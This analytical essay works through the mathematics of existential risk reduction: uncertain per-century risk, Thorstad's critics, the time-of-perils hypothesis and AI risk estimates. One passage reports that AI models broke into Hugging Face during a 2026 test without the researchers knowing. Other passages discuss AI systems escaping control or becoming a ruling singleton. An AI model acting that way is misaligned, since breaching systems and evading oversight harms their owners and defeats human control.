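Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 10% chance that it is 0.01% in every century. Humanity can then expect about 1,003 further centuries, which is the weighted average of four centuries at the higher risk and 9,999 at the lower one. More than 99% of that expected future comes from the 10% chance that the risk is low. If the risk were known to be 18%, the average of the two possible risks, humanity could expect only 4.6 further centuries. (The calculations here and in the tables below are this report's own.)

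The two answers differ because the length of the future depends on 1/r, which rises steeply as r approaches zero. Lowering the risk from 20% to 18% adds about half a century, while lowering it from 0.02% to 0.01% adds 5,000 centuries. We should therefore average 1/r over the possible levels of risk, rather than take 1/r of the average risk.

The same applies to the annual rates that Ng and Stern used. Someone who thinks that 0.01% and 0.1% are equally likely can expect humanity to last another 5,500 years, though the average rate of 0.055% would give only about 1,800.

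In an extreme case, the risk per century is constant but unknown, and every value between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Humanity then has a 1/(n + 1) chance of surviving n further centuries, so its chance of surviving this century is only 1/2. Yet the expected number of further centuries is infinite, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit.

### Why surviving is evidence of safety

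If people don't know the level of risk, they should lower their estimate of it the longer humanity survives, even if the risk itself never changes. The table shows this for the example with a 90% chance of a 20% risk and a 10% chance of a 0.01% risk.

| Centuries survived | Chance of surviving that long | Chance, by then, that the risk is 0.01% | Estimated risk for the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
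| 0 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 51% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 11% | 91% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 99.99% | 0.013% |

At a known risk of 18% per century, humanity would have about one chance in 20,000 of lasting fifty centuries. A commenter under Thorstad's online summary compared models that mistakenly treat the risk as known to sports forecasts. If a forecaster expects a basketball team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the team was probably better than the forecaster thought, rather than lucky game after game. The commenter calculated that three of the thirty NBA teams had recently won so many games that a simple model with fixed odds would have given each less than one chance in a thousand of doing so.

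Shulman compares this to a result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that when the discount rate is uncertain, the average rate approaches the lowest plausible rate over long periods. High rates shrink distant benefits to almost nothing, so nearly all the present value of those benefits comes from the possibility that the rate is low. The chance of surviving works like a discount factor. In the example, humanity's chance of lasting fifty centuries is close to 10%, the probability that the low risk is the true one. Doubt about the low risk therefore reduces the value of the distant future to a tenth once, not every century.

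This reasoning works only if surviving can teach people some lasting fact about the level of risk. Adamczewski describes one view on which it can: if a few causes, such as wars between major powers and pandemics, produce most of the risk, then surviving another thousand centuries would be compelling evidence that people had dealt with them. He contrasts this with Bostrom's picture of technologies as balls drawn from an urn, where a black ball destroys civilization. If the urn is bottomless, each draw carries some new risk, however many earlier draws humanity has survived.

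But even with a bottomless urn, people would not know what share of the balls was black. A long series of safe draws would be evidence that black balls were rare, so the estimated risk would still fall, though not to zero. People would learn nothing from surviving only if they already knew the share, or if later balls came from a different part of the urn.

### Whether present and future risk go together

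Weitzman's result tells us how much a distant future is worth, but not how much an action today adds to it. For that, we also need to know how present risk is related to later risk. If the risk is r₁ this century and r in every later one, a relative reduction is worth fr₁ × v/r, as before. When r₁ and r are uncertain, we average over the possibilities:

fv × average of (r₁/r)

Suppose that the same unknown risk applies now and later, with a 90% chance that it is 20% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. In the dangerous world, a 10% relative reduction removes two percentage points and surviving is worth 5v. In the safe world, it removes only 0.001 points and surviving is worth 10,000v. The reduction is therefore worth 0.1v in either world, and so also 0.1v on average:

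90% × (0.02 × 5v) + 10% × (0.00001 × 10,000v) = 0.1v

Now suppose that this century's risk is 20% regardless, and that only later risk is uncertain. There is a 90% chance that it will be 20% and a 10% chance that it will be 0.01%. The reduction removes two points in both cases:

0.02 × (90% × 5v + 10% × 10,000v) = about 20v

If the chance of a low later risk is only 1%, the reduction is still worth about 2.1v. Both calculations with a 10% chance of low later risk use the same probabilities for the same possible futures after this century. Yet prevention is worth 200 times as much in the second, where the risk this century is independent of the risk later.

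The result for a shared risk holds no matter how long the expected future is. Even if every constant risk between 0% and 100% is equally likely, which makes the expected future infinite, a 10% relative reduction is worth exactly 0.1v.

Multiplying averages is an easy mistake to make here. In the case with one shared risk, the action removes 1.8 percentage points of risk on average, and surviving is worth about 1,004v on average. Their product is 18v, but the action is worth only 0.1v. Another commenter on Thorstad's summary described the mistake as taking the danger from permanently vulnerable worlds and the long future from permanently safe ones. In a footnote, Thorstad makes a related complaint about Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who separately estimated the number of catastrophes and the life-years lost in each, although riskier futures contain fewer expected life-years.

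The estimates of risk in the table above fall from 18% now to almost none after fifty centuries only because the dangerous worlds drop out. Treating that fall as a time of perils would be the same mistake. If the fall were real, Holmes's formula would value the 10% reduction at about 22v. But the action helps almost nobody except people in the dangerous worlds, where the risk stays at 20%. Of every 18,000 catastrophes it prevents, all but about one would have happened in those worlds.

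Present and future risk may also be partly related. The next table still assumes a 10% chance that later risk is 0.01%, and a present risk of 20% if later risk is 20%. It varies only this century's risk if later risk is 0.01%.

| Risk this century if later risk is 0.01% | Value of a 10% reduction |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.2v |
| 1% | 1.1v |
| 5% | 5.1v |
| 20% | 20v |

The value of prevention therefore depends on how likely lasting safety would be if people had just averted a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. That probability may be much lower than the overall probability of lasting safety. For example, if the catastrophe was close because governments are reckless, the same governments remain in charge after it is averted, whereas later centuries may be much safer if the danger came from a single unusual weapon (own examples).

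Some dangers depend on one unknown fact and don't recur every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes this point about superintelligent AI, quoting Talbot Page's remark that in such cases "there is only one 'trial.'" The feared catastrophe is either possible or not, and if people try the technology and survive, they have little more to fear from it. Risk could therefore be high now and low later.

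Delaying the trial may still be worth little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a physics experiment would kill everyone, and that later risk is otherwise 0.01% per century (own example). People plan to run it this century, and an action gives a 10% chance of stopping them. If the experiment is harmless, stopping it prevents nothing. If it is lethal but the next generation runs it anyway, stopping it gains only one century, so the action's expected value is 0.02v. If people instead learn that it is lethal and never run it, the expected value is 200v. With dangers of this kind, nearly all the value comes from making later attempts safe or preventing them permanently.

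### The objection from a small chance of lasting safety

A pessimist who accepts all this can still reply that risk might be high this century and low later. Thorstad's critics argue that even a modest credence in this "time of perils" hypothesis makes prevention extremely valuable. The table gives the value of a 10% reduction in this century's risk, which is 20% in every case. From next century, risk either falls to the level shown or stays at 20%.

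| Chance that later risk is low | Low risk = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1v | 10v | 100v | 10,000v |
| 10% | 0.3v | 2.1v | 20v | 2,000v |
| 1% | 0.1v | 0.3v | 2.1v | 200v |
| 0.1% | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.3v | 20v |

Shulman thinks civilization is more than 50% likely to reach a robust and stable state if it survives. Its expected lifetime would then be almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain. In the table, lowering the chance of safety from 100% to 50% only halves the value of prevention, while lowering the risk from 0.1% to one in a million changes it a thousandfold. Shulman argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires far more than 99% confidence that humanity will never become safe, and that such confidence is implausible.

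Bentham's Bulldog reaches the same conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. High risk cancels the value of a vast future only if the probability of each possible future falls about as fast as its size grows. Some models have that property, but anyone who gives some credence to a different model will still assign a noticeable probability to an enormous future, which will account for most of the average. This is a good objection to treating constant risk as known, but it doesn't address the link between present and future risk. If the two are the same, prevention is worth only 0.1v even when the expected future is enormous.

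Ord has replied to Thorstad in similar terms. Thorstad had pointed out that a billion-year future requires an extraordinary fall in risk. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, risk must be below about two in a million per century. Ord answered that the action doesn't have to cause this fall, as long as there is some chance that it will happen anyway if humanity survives. He gave the example of the nautilus family of shelled sea animals, which has lasted about 500 million years. If humanity had even one chance in 400 of lasting that long, this alone would give it an expected future of more than a million years, the figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

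On the Simple Model's scale, that chance would make a 10% cut in a present risk of 20% worth about 250v (own arithmetic). The nautilus is weak evidence for that chance, both because we notice it only for having survived when most other lineages didn't and because it never invented anything that could destroy it. But it shows that very low risk is possible over such long periods.

### Whether 0.01% per century is low

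The forum commenter who favoured logistic growth also objected to Thorstad's lowest post-peril risk, 0.01% per century. A civilization facing that risk would have almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years, which the commenter found absurd. The commenter is right that the chance is tiny. Ten billion years is 100 million centuries, and the chance of surviving them all at that risk is less than one in 10^4,000. On average, such a civilization would last only a million years (own arithmetic).

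Adamczewski discusses a similar argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought it would be overconfident to put humanity's chance of surviving a billion years below 1%. Adamczewski replies that humanity would have to survive each of ten million centuries, and that a very low probability no longer seems overconfident once this is considered. Even if the risk were known to be one in a million per century and independent between centuries, the chance of lasting a billion years would be less than one in 20,000.

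His reply works if we know that each century brings an independent danger. If we don't know this, the ten million claims are not independent, because surviving earlier centuries makes survival in later ones more likely. A risk of 0.01% per century may be a sensible best guess, but treating it as certain rules out every much longer future. A one in ten thousand chance that later risk is one in a hundred million per century would add as much to the value of prevention as certainty that it is 0.01% (own arithmetic).

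Thorstad responded that avoiding eventual extinction usually requires risk to keep falling indefinitely, at an exponential rate or faster. Risk does have to keep falling towards zero, but it can fall more slowly than that. If the risk is 1/4 this century, 1/9 the next, 1/16 the one after, and so on, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving forever (own arithmetic). His underlying point still holds, because anyone who expects humanity to avoid extinction has to explain why risk would keep falling.

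### Thorstad's replies

Thorstad accepts the arithmetic of the small-credence objection, agreeing that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the time of perils hypothesis would, on many assumptions, give prevention astronomical value. That requires more than low risk in later centuries. If later risk falls to one in a million per century and each century is worth v, a one in a million chance of this scenario raises the value of the 10% reduction only from 0.1v to 0.12v. If each of those safe centuries is instead worth a million v, the same chance raises the value to about 20,000v (own arithmetic).

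Thorstad insists that the fall in risk has to be permanent. He also replies that people who rely on a small credence in the hypothesis still have to argue for that credence, because the hypothesis is surprising. Under it, risk was moderate for a long time, has recently risen, will soon drop to almost nothing and will then stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this, so without a specific argument he would expect people to give the hypothesis a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

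A commenter replied that every alternative is surprising too. Humanity has existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk can't always have been high. Anyone who thinks it is high now already believes that it rose sharply, and the remaining question is whether it will stay high or fall again. The commenter saw no reason to think staying high was vastly more likely. Another commenter pointed out that under many simple patterns, risk is more likely to stay high. If large changes in risk are rare, for example, the next one may be far off. The hypothesis also requires a fall that is both very large and soon, which is only one of the ways that risk could fall. The first commenter then conceded that such considerations might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false, but not 99.999%.

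That leaves a credence of between 0.1% and 10% that risk will fall. The 10% reduction is worth between 0.3v and 20v if later risk would be 0.01%, and between 20v and 2,000v if it would be one in a million. Thorstad is right that we shouldn't give a hypothesis a 1% probability just because someone can describe it. But to justify a probability below one in a million, we would need detailed knowledge of how technology and politics will develop over thousands of years, which nobody has. The specific arguments for a fall in risk don't prove that it will happen, but they are good enough to justify a probability well above one in a million.

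Thorstad doesn't expect this reply alone to defeat the case for prevention. He describes his approach as making supporters of prevention shed zeroes from their estimates of its value. Suppose someone believes at first that the best work on existential risk is 10^15 times as valuable as the best alternative. Giving the time of perils a one in 100,000 chance removes five zeroes. Doubts about the ethical theory might remove another, and so might the possibility that the future will be bad. The advantage in this example is still 10^8, but Thorstad suggests that uncertainty about the time of perils might remove between three and ten zeroes, and other considerations could remove more. Fewer zeroes have to go if the starting figure is low, such as 20v.

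### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Some defenders start from much larger figures. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives a 0.01% chance to the estimate that the future could hold 10^52 happy people. Reducing existential risk by one part in 10^20 would then create 10^28 lives in expectation. The post also appeals to fanaticism, the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a guaranteed modest benefit if the outcome is good enough. It adds that the chance of infinite value is not zero.

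Replies posted under it in December 2025 challenged this reasoning. One commenter noted that if a slight chance of infinite value makes one action infinitely valuable, it does the same for every other action, so it can't show which action is best. The commenter also thought that expected payoffs usually decline as the promised reward grows, and saw no reason to exempt astronomical rewards. Another said the case for prevention now depends on extra assumptions, such as that a dangerous technology could also remove all other dangers, and that many people, including funders, don't share these assumptions. That commenter knew of almost no serious expected-value estimate that accounts for these complications.

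Ord suggested that Thorstad would do better to accept the estimates as averages and question whether averages should guide decisions. Much of the expected value comes from a small chance of extremely valuable futures, and many people think it unreasonable to stake everything on such a chance.

The objection has little force against a 10% chance of lasting safety, since people insure their houses against much less likely events. But the chance that an action secures a long future can be far smaller. If a donor reduces a 20% risk by one billionth of its size, and there is a 10% chance of lasting safety afterwards, the donation has about one chance in 50 billion of securing a long future (own arithmetic). That chance is tiny mainly because the donation is small. If enough people contributed to remove the whole risk, they would together have one chance in fifty. If the chance of lasting safety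 were only one in a billion, no number of donors could raise their joint chance above one in five billion, and any extra time they gained would almost certainly be only a few centuries.

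## Should people who fear an AI catastrophe value prevention less?

Someone who thinks AI may well cause an existential catastrophe this century doesn't have to expect the same danger in every later century. They may fear a one-time event, the arrival of systems far more capable than people. If so, the more likely they think the catastrophe is, the more reason they have to prevent it. The answer changes if AI stays dangerous for many centuries, or if whatever makes it dangerous now would make later technologies dangerous too.

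### The dispute over the definition of pessimism

Thorstad's online summary defined existential risk pessimism as a claim about risk per century, and a commenter doubted that many people believed it. The estimates Thorstad cited ran only to 2100, and the people who made them probably didn't expect a risk of about 20% in every century after that. Another reader added that Ord gives humanity a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk were one in six in every century, that chance would be zero. On Ord's figures, humanity has a 60% chance of permanently avoiding catastrophe if it gets through this century (own arithmetic).

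Thorstad replied to the commenter that his definition of pessimism did imply high risk in all centuries, or at least failed to rule it out, and he agreed that many pessimists instead accept the time of perils hypothesis. He said his paper could be read as an argument that they should accept it. His first draft had defined pessimism as a view about this century alone, but he then had to keep repeating that the models also assumed constant risk, which was clumsy and gave away the solution too early. Readers complained, so he changed the definition, and other readers complained about the new one. The commenter suggested presenting constant high risk as a view that someone might hold, without attributing it to Ord.

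The published article, *High risk, low reward*, went back to defining pessimism as a view about this century. That definition fits the estimates better, but it makes the article's main claim harder to defend. According to the abstract, pessimism "significantly reduces the value of existential risk mitigation" across a range of assumptions. A high risk this century doesn't reduce that value by itself, because it only adds to the danger that people could remove. The claim also requires the danger to continue after this century, and someone can give a high estimate of AI risk without accepting that.

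### What current estimates cover

Few estimates of AI risk refer to later centuries. In December 2024, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and it published the results in September 2026. In its main question, it asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity (English wording from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

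The question sets no time limit. The 2023 survey also asked about the next 100 years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for that version. If researchers expected a 14.4% risk in every century, they should have put the risk at 54% over five centuries and 100% over all time (own arithmetic). Their mean answer without a time limit was only 16.2%, which suggests they were thinking of one dangerous period.

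That is weak evidence, because many respondents may not have noticed that the question had no time limit. Answers to this survey also depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

Several recent estimates cover only ten years. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to estimate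 it. A 10% risk in every decade would compound to about 65% over a century (own arithmetic), but neither article reports Hubinger or Hinton claiming that the risk would repeat.

Individual estimates differ far more than the survey medians do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates of the probability of "doom" ranging from below 0.01% (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). It warns that people use "doom" to mean different things, from extinction to a permanent loss of power.

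### One dangerous century or five

Suppose that AI is the only serious danger, and that the risk falls to 0.1% per century once it has passed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's AI risk by a tenth of its size. The middle column assumes that the danger ends after this century. The right-hand column uses the time of perils formula and assumes that the danger continues at the same level for five centuries, including this one (own arithmetic).

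| AI risk per dangerous century | Danger this century only | Danger for five centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1v | 0.96v |
| 10% | 10v | 6.6v |
| 50% | 50v | 3.2v |
| 90% | 90v | 0.1v |

If the danger comes only once, prevention is worth 90 times as much to someone who puts the risk at 90% as to someone who puts it at 1%. But if the danger lasts five centuries, prevention is worth only about a ninth as much to the first person as to the second. Someone who expects a 90% risk in each of the four centuries after this one gives humanity one chance in 10,000 of surviving them, so getting through this century gains very little.

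If the risk is 10%, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, the length of the danger matters much less. Prevention is worth several times more than at 1%, whether the danger comes once or lasts five centuries. But someone who raises their estimate from 10% to 50% should value prevention five times as much if the danger comes once, and about half as much if it lasts five centuries.

### What might follow if humanity survives advanced AI

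Thorstad's 2023 article, *High risk, low reward*, takes no position on whether AI could end the dangerous period. He explains in a footnote that the question involves too many conceptual and empirical issues for one paper. In the abstract of his 2022 forum post, he likewise rejects only arguments for a time of perils that don't appeal to AI. When commenters said that many people expect risk to fall because of AI, he was happy for them to read the post as showing how important it is to be right about AI.

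His later paper on mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk goes further and broadly assumes that humanity is not in a time of perils. A forum post titled *Summary* says that he justifies this assumption in his earlier work, but that work cannot justify it to someone who expects AI to make humanity safe.

#### Lasting safety

The best-known argument that AI could end the danger comes from Bostrom. If an AI system could improve itself very quickly, the project that built it might get far ahead of every rival. The system, or the people controlling it, could then become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency that makes the decisions at the global level. A singleton could stop anyone from releasing an engineered virus, starting a nuclear war or building a rival AI. It could also destroy humanity. Someone who accepts this argument has a consistent reason to think the danger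 is very high and will come only once.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a more cautious case, using a distinction from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nuclear war is a state risk, which lasts as long as the weapons exist, but superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, which ends once the transition is over. The post gives a 5% to 10% chance that a benign singleton, space settlement or something unforeseen will ensure humanity's long-term survival. A reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, and the reply was that the figure was a personal judgement, though 0.5% seemed too low.

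Suppose that the AI risk is 10% this century, and that surviving the century brings a 5% to 10% chance of lasting safety but otherwise leaves the risk at 10% per century forever. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, is then worth between 0.6v and 1.1v if "safety" means a risk of 0.1% per century, and between 500v and 1,000v if it means a risk of one in a million (own arithmetic). Even a small chance of lasting safety can therefore make reducing the risk very valuable, but only if that safety is close to complete.

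A commenter on Thorstad's summary quoted a related argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky argues that advanced AI could create very stable civilizations with fixed values, which might then fill the galaxy for billions of years. If people develop AI this century that can automate scientific research, he puts the chance of this happening this century at 25% or more. Stability would make the future long, but if the fixed values were bad enough, the result would itself be an existential catastrophe.

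Humanity might also become safer without a single ruler. AI could help people detect new diseases, design vaccines and secure computer networks, so the cheap defences that Shulman expects would arrive sooner. For this to end the danger, AI would have to help defenders more than it helps attackers, and nobody knows whether it will.

#### Danger that continues as AI spreads

If no one gains lasting control, many governments, companies and individuals may run powerful systems. Each new system could escape control or help someone build a weapon, so the danger would become a state risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism* concedes that some risk might persist unless a benign AI gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

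Smaller losses of control have already happened more than once. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in 2026, unknown to the researchers running it. Other AI companies soon disclosed similar incidents. These were nowhere near existential catastrophes, and people may learn from them how to prevent worse ones, but surviving one failure clearly didn't end the danger of others.

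#### Further dangerous transitions

Humanity could also survive advanced AI and then face another technology that is dangerous to introduce. AI may speed up research, and some of the resulting inventions could be as destructive as AI. One commenter under Thorstad's summary proposed modelling the future as a series of inventions, some dangerous and some protective. The risk would depend on how well prepared the world was for each one. The commenter thought it quite possible that few such technologies remain to be discovered, in which case the series would end.

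Existing dangers might also continue. Thorstad pointed out in the same discussion that Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the total from other human-caused risks, including engineered pandemics, at 8.6%. Surviving AI would not remove those other risks unless AI also helped to control them.

The table gives the value of cutting this century's AI risk by a tenth under each of these possibilities, for someone who puts that risk at 10% (own calculations).

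| What follows this century | Value of the reduction |
|---|---|
| Risk falls to 0.1% permanently | 10v |
| Two more centuries at 10%, then 0.1% permanently | 8.1v |
| One century in every ten at 10%, the rest at 0.1%, forever | 0.9v |
| No further danger from AI, but other risks stay at 8.6% | 0.1v |
| 10% in every century | 0.1v |

Two later dangerous transitions would reduce the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by only a fifth, because humanity would probably survive them. An endless series of such transitions would reduce it by more than nine tenths, even with 900 years of near safety between them.

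If people think of AI as a one-time danger, but accept Ord's figure for risks other than AI and expect those risks to stay that high, preventing an AI catastrophe is worth hardly more to them than it would be if AI stayed dangerous forever. To value prevention highly, they have to expect humanity to bring the other risks under control too, with or without the help of AI.

### Thorstad's criticism of the singularity hypothesis

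Bostrom's argument for a singleton relies on AI improving extremely fast. Thorstad (2024) disputes this assumption in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, their intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

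Thorstad argues that so extraordinary a claim requires very strong evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept improving at a steady rate, but the productivity of research on them fell eighteenfold.
- A process can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. If AI speeds up nine tenths of the work enormously but leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast.
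- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit further progress in hardware.
- Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

These points are stronger against sustained growth than against a few years of rapid growth, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe or let one project pull ahead. David Thorstad said in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast episode recorded in October 2025, that he wrote the paper around 2020 or 2021, so much of its evidence predates the systems that worry people now.

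He still rejected the hypothesis in the interview. He objected to people who defend a "weak" version in which AI only reaches human-level ability, because he thinks that is a different claim and needs its own argument. But he said some people were turning to arguments for AI risk that don't depend on an intelligence explosion and have increasingly good data behind them. He is writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, that will combine his papers on AI with his other objections to putting the far future first.

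His criticism of the singularity hypothesis affects estimates of both the danger from AI and the chance that AI will end all other dangers. Slower progress would make it harder for an AI system to overpower humanity, because people would have more time to respond. It would also make it harder for any system to gain lasting control, because rivals would have more time to catch up. Someone who gives up the hypothesis should therefore lower both estimates.

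Suppose that AI would pose a 20% risk this century and a 0.1% risk per century afterwards if there is an intelligence explosion, and a 5% risk in every century if there isn't. If someone lowers their credence in an explosion from 50% to 5%, their estimate of this century's AI risk falls from 12.5% to about 6%, and the value of reducing that risk by 10% falls from 10v to 1.1v (own arithmetic). In this case, someone who fears AI more has much more reason to value prevention.

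People who are equally afraid of an AI catastrophe may have reason to value prevention differently. Some authors argue that AI poses an existential risk without assuming an intelligence explosion, and Thorstad commends the attempt. Someone convinced by these arguments might put the risk this century as high as Bostrom's followers do, but has one less reason to think the risk will end soon. They should therefore value prevention less than Bostrom's followers do, unless they have another reason to expect it to end soon.

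### If the causes of the danger persist

People may also fear AI because of how governments and companies behave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, said that neither company was acting responsibly. According to International Business Times, he thinks people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race to be first. If weak regulation and fierce competition make AI dangerous, they may also make the next powerful technology dangerous. Thorstad's doubts about whether governments will pay for safety support the same conclusion.

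To test this, suppose that institutions are either permanently careful or permanently reckless. Careful institutions would mean a 5% risk from AI this century and a total risk of 0.1% per century afterwards. Reckless ones would mean a 40% risk from AI this century and a 10% risk per century afterwards, from AI or something else. The table shows what happens as someone becomes more pessimistic about institutions, and repeats the intelligence explosion example for comparison (own arithmetic).

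| What the person believes | AI risk this century | Value of a 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion 5% likely | 6% | 1.1v |
| Explosion 50% likely | 12.5% | 10v |
| Reckless institutions 10% likely | 8.5% | 4.5v |
| Reckless institutions 90% likely | 36.5% | 0.9v |

Fear of an explosion raises the value of prevention about ninefold, while fear of reckless institutions lowers it about fivefold. If institutions are reckless, there is more danger to remove now but far less future to protect. This is the best reason to think that many people who fear AI should value prevention less than they do, because it applies even if AI itself is dangerous only once.

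However, recklessness about AI may be partly a result of the technology itself. Companies might race to build superintelligence because they believe the first to build it will gain an unmatchable lead, which few other inventions offer. A frightening near miss could also make institutions more careful. People should therefore expect the danger to continue only to the extent that its causes are general and lasting.

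A pessimist who blames institutions should value most technical work on AI safety less and lasting institutional reform far more. In the example, the expected future is worth 6v if institutions are reckless and 950v if they are careful. An action with a 1% chance of making reckless institutions permanently careful would therefore be worth about 9v, while a technical fix that removed a tenth of this century's AI risk would be worth 0.4v (own arithmetic).

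### If catastrophe is almost certain

So far, we have assumed that the same effort removes the same fraction of the risk, however high the risk is. That becomes implausible when catastrophe is almost certain. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, but cutting a 99% risk by a tenth raises it from 1% to almost 11%. Someone who thinks nearly every course of events ends in disaster has no reason to expect a modest project to make survival about eleven times as likely.

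At these levels, it is more reasonable to assume that the same effort shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, whatever the initial risk. A small shift then lowers the risk by an amount proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the initial risk. If the danger comes only once, the value of surviving it doesn't depend on r, so prevention is most valuable when the risk is 50%. The table assumes a later risk of 0.1% per century (own arithmetic).

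| AI risk this century | Cut of a tenth of the risk | Log-odds lowered by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1v | 0.1v |
| 10% | 10v | 0.9v |
| 50% | 50v | 2.5v |
| 90% | 90v | 0.9v |
| 99% | 99v | 0.1v |

In the right-hand column, equal effort is worth the same to someone who expects a 90% chance of catastrophe as to someone who expects a 10% chance, and the same at 99% as at 1%. The survey medians and Hinton's figure are well below 50%, so for most people, a higher estimate of the chance of a one-time danger should still raise the value of preventing it.

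Even people who are nearly certain of disaster may think some actions would greatly reduce the risk. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Because their near-certainty depends on someone building it, they can consistently believe that not building it would greatly reduce the risk, while a little more safety research at the laboratories would achieve almost nothing.

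Suppose that the risk is 95%, and that a campaign has a 5% chance of persuading governments to prohibit such systems permanently. If other risks total only 0.1% per century, the campaign is worth about 48v. If the prohibition lasted only one century and the same risk then returned, the campaign would be worth only 0.05v (own arithmetic). A temporary prohibition is therefore valuable mainly if people use the time to find a safer method. Enforcing a prohibition might also start a war. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries violating limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres.

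A permanent ban on advanced AI looks worse if only AI can end the time of perils. Suppose other risks would stay at 8.6% per century without advanced AI, but would fall to 0.1% if people built it safely. With the ban, the expected future is worth about 11v. Without it, the 5% chance of surviving AI and becoming safe is worth about 50v (own arithmetic). On these assumptions, building advanced AI has the higher expected value even at a 95% risk of extinction, which many people would take as a reason to doubt the assumptions or the method. A pause long enough to halve the risk of extinction from AI would be far better than either choice.

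### When each answer is right

If the danger from AI is temporary, a higher estimate of the risk makes prevention more valuable, but only up to a point that depends on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts N centuries and a given effort cuts the risk by the same fraction whatever its size, the value of prevention peaks at a risk of about 1/N per century. If the effort instead shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, the value is roughly proportional to r(1 − r)^N, where r is the risk per century, and peaks at r = 1/(N + 1) (own derivation). For each risk estimate, the table shows the longest period of danger, counting this century, for which someone with that estimate should value prevention at least as much as anyone with a lower estimate. It assumes that risk is very low after the danger ends.

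| AI risk per dangerous century | Equal effort removes an equal fraction | Equal effort shifts log-odds equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 centuries | 19 centuries |
| 10% | 10 centuries | 9 centuries |
| 25% | 4 centuries | 3 centuries |
| 50% | 2 centuries | 1 century |
| 90% | 1 century | None |

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% can have more reason to value prevention than people who worry less, even if they are unsure whether the danger will last one century or several. For someone who puts it at 90%, this holds only if this century is the only dangerous one and their efforts remove as large a fraction of the risk as they would if the risk were low.

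If AI will be equally dangerous in every century, greater fear of it is never a reason to value prevention more under either assumption. Greater fear can also be a reason to value preventing a one-time catastrophe less, if the causes of that catastrophe will keep later risk high.

If AI poses a one-time risk and other risks stay at 8.6% per century, cutting the AI risk by a tenth of its level is worth 0.1v when that risk is 10% and about 1v when it is 90% (own arithmetic). People who expect such a one-time risk should value preventing an AI catastrophe more than people who think AI is safe, but they have no grounds for calling the value of prevention astronomical unless later centuries will be worth far more than this one.

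## What prevention is worth if the pessimistic model is right

A project can be well worth its cost even if its value is far from astronomical. If eight billion people are alive throughout a century, v is 800 billion years of life. On the Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at any level of risk. That is 80 billion years of life, or a billion people each living another eighty years (own arithmetic).

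*High risk, low reward* compares a one-trillionth cut in risk with lifting several people out of poverty. That cut is worth only about ten months of one person's life (own arithmetic). Both figures come from the same model and differ only because the actions remove different amounts of risk. Neither figure includes what the action would cost.

### How much risk a given sum removes

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so $1 billion buys ten million years of life. To match that on the Simple Model, $1 billion would have to cut this century's risk by one part in 80,000, for example from 20% to 19.99975% (my arithmetic).

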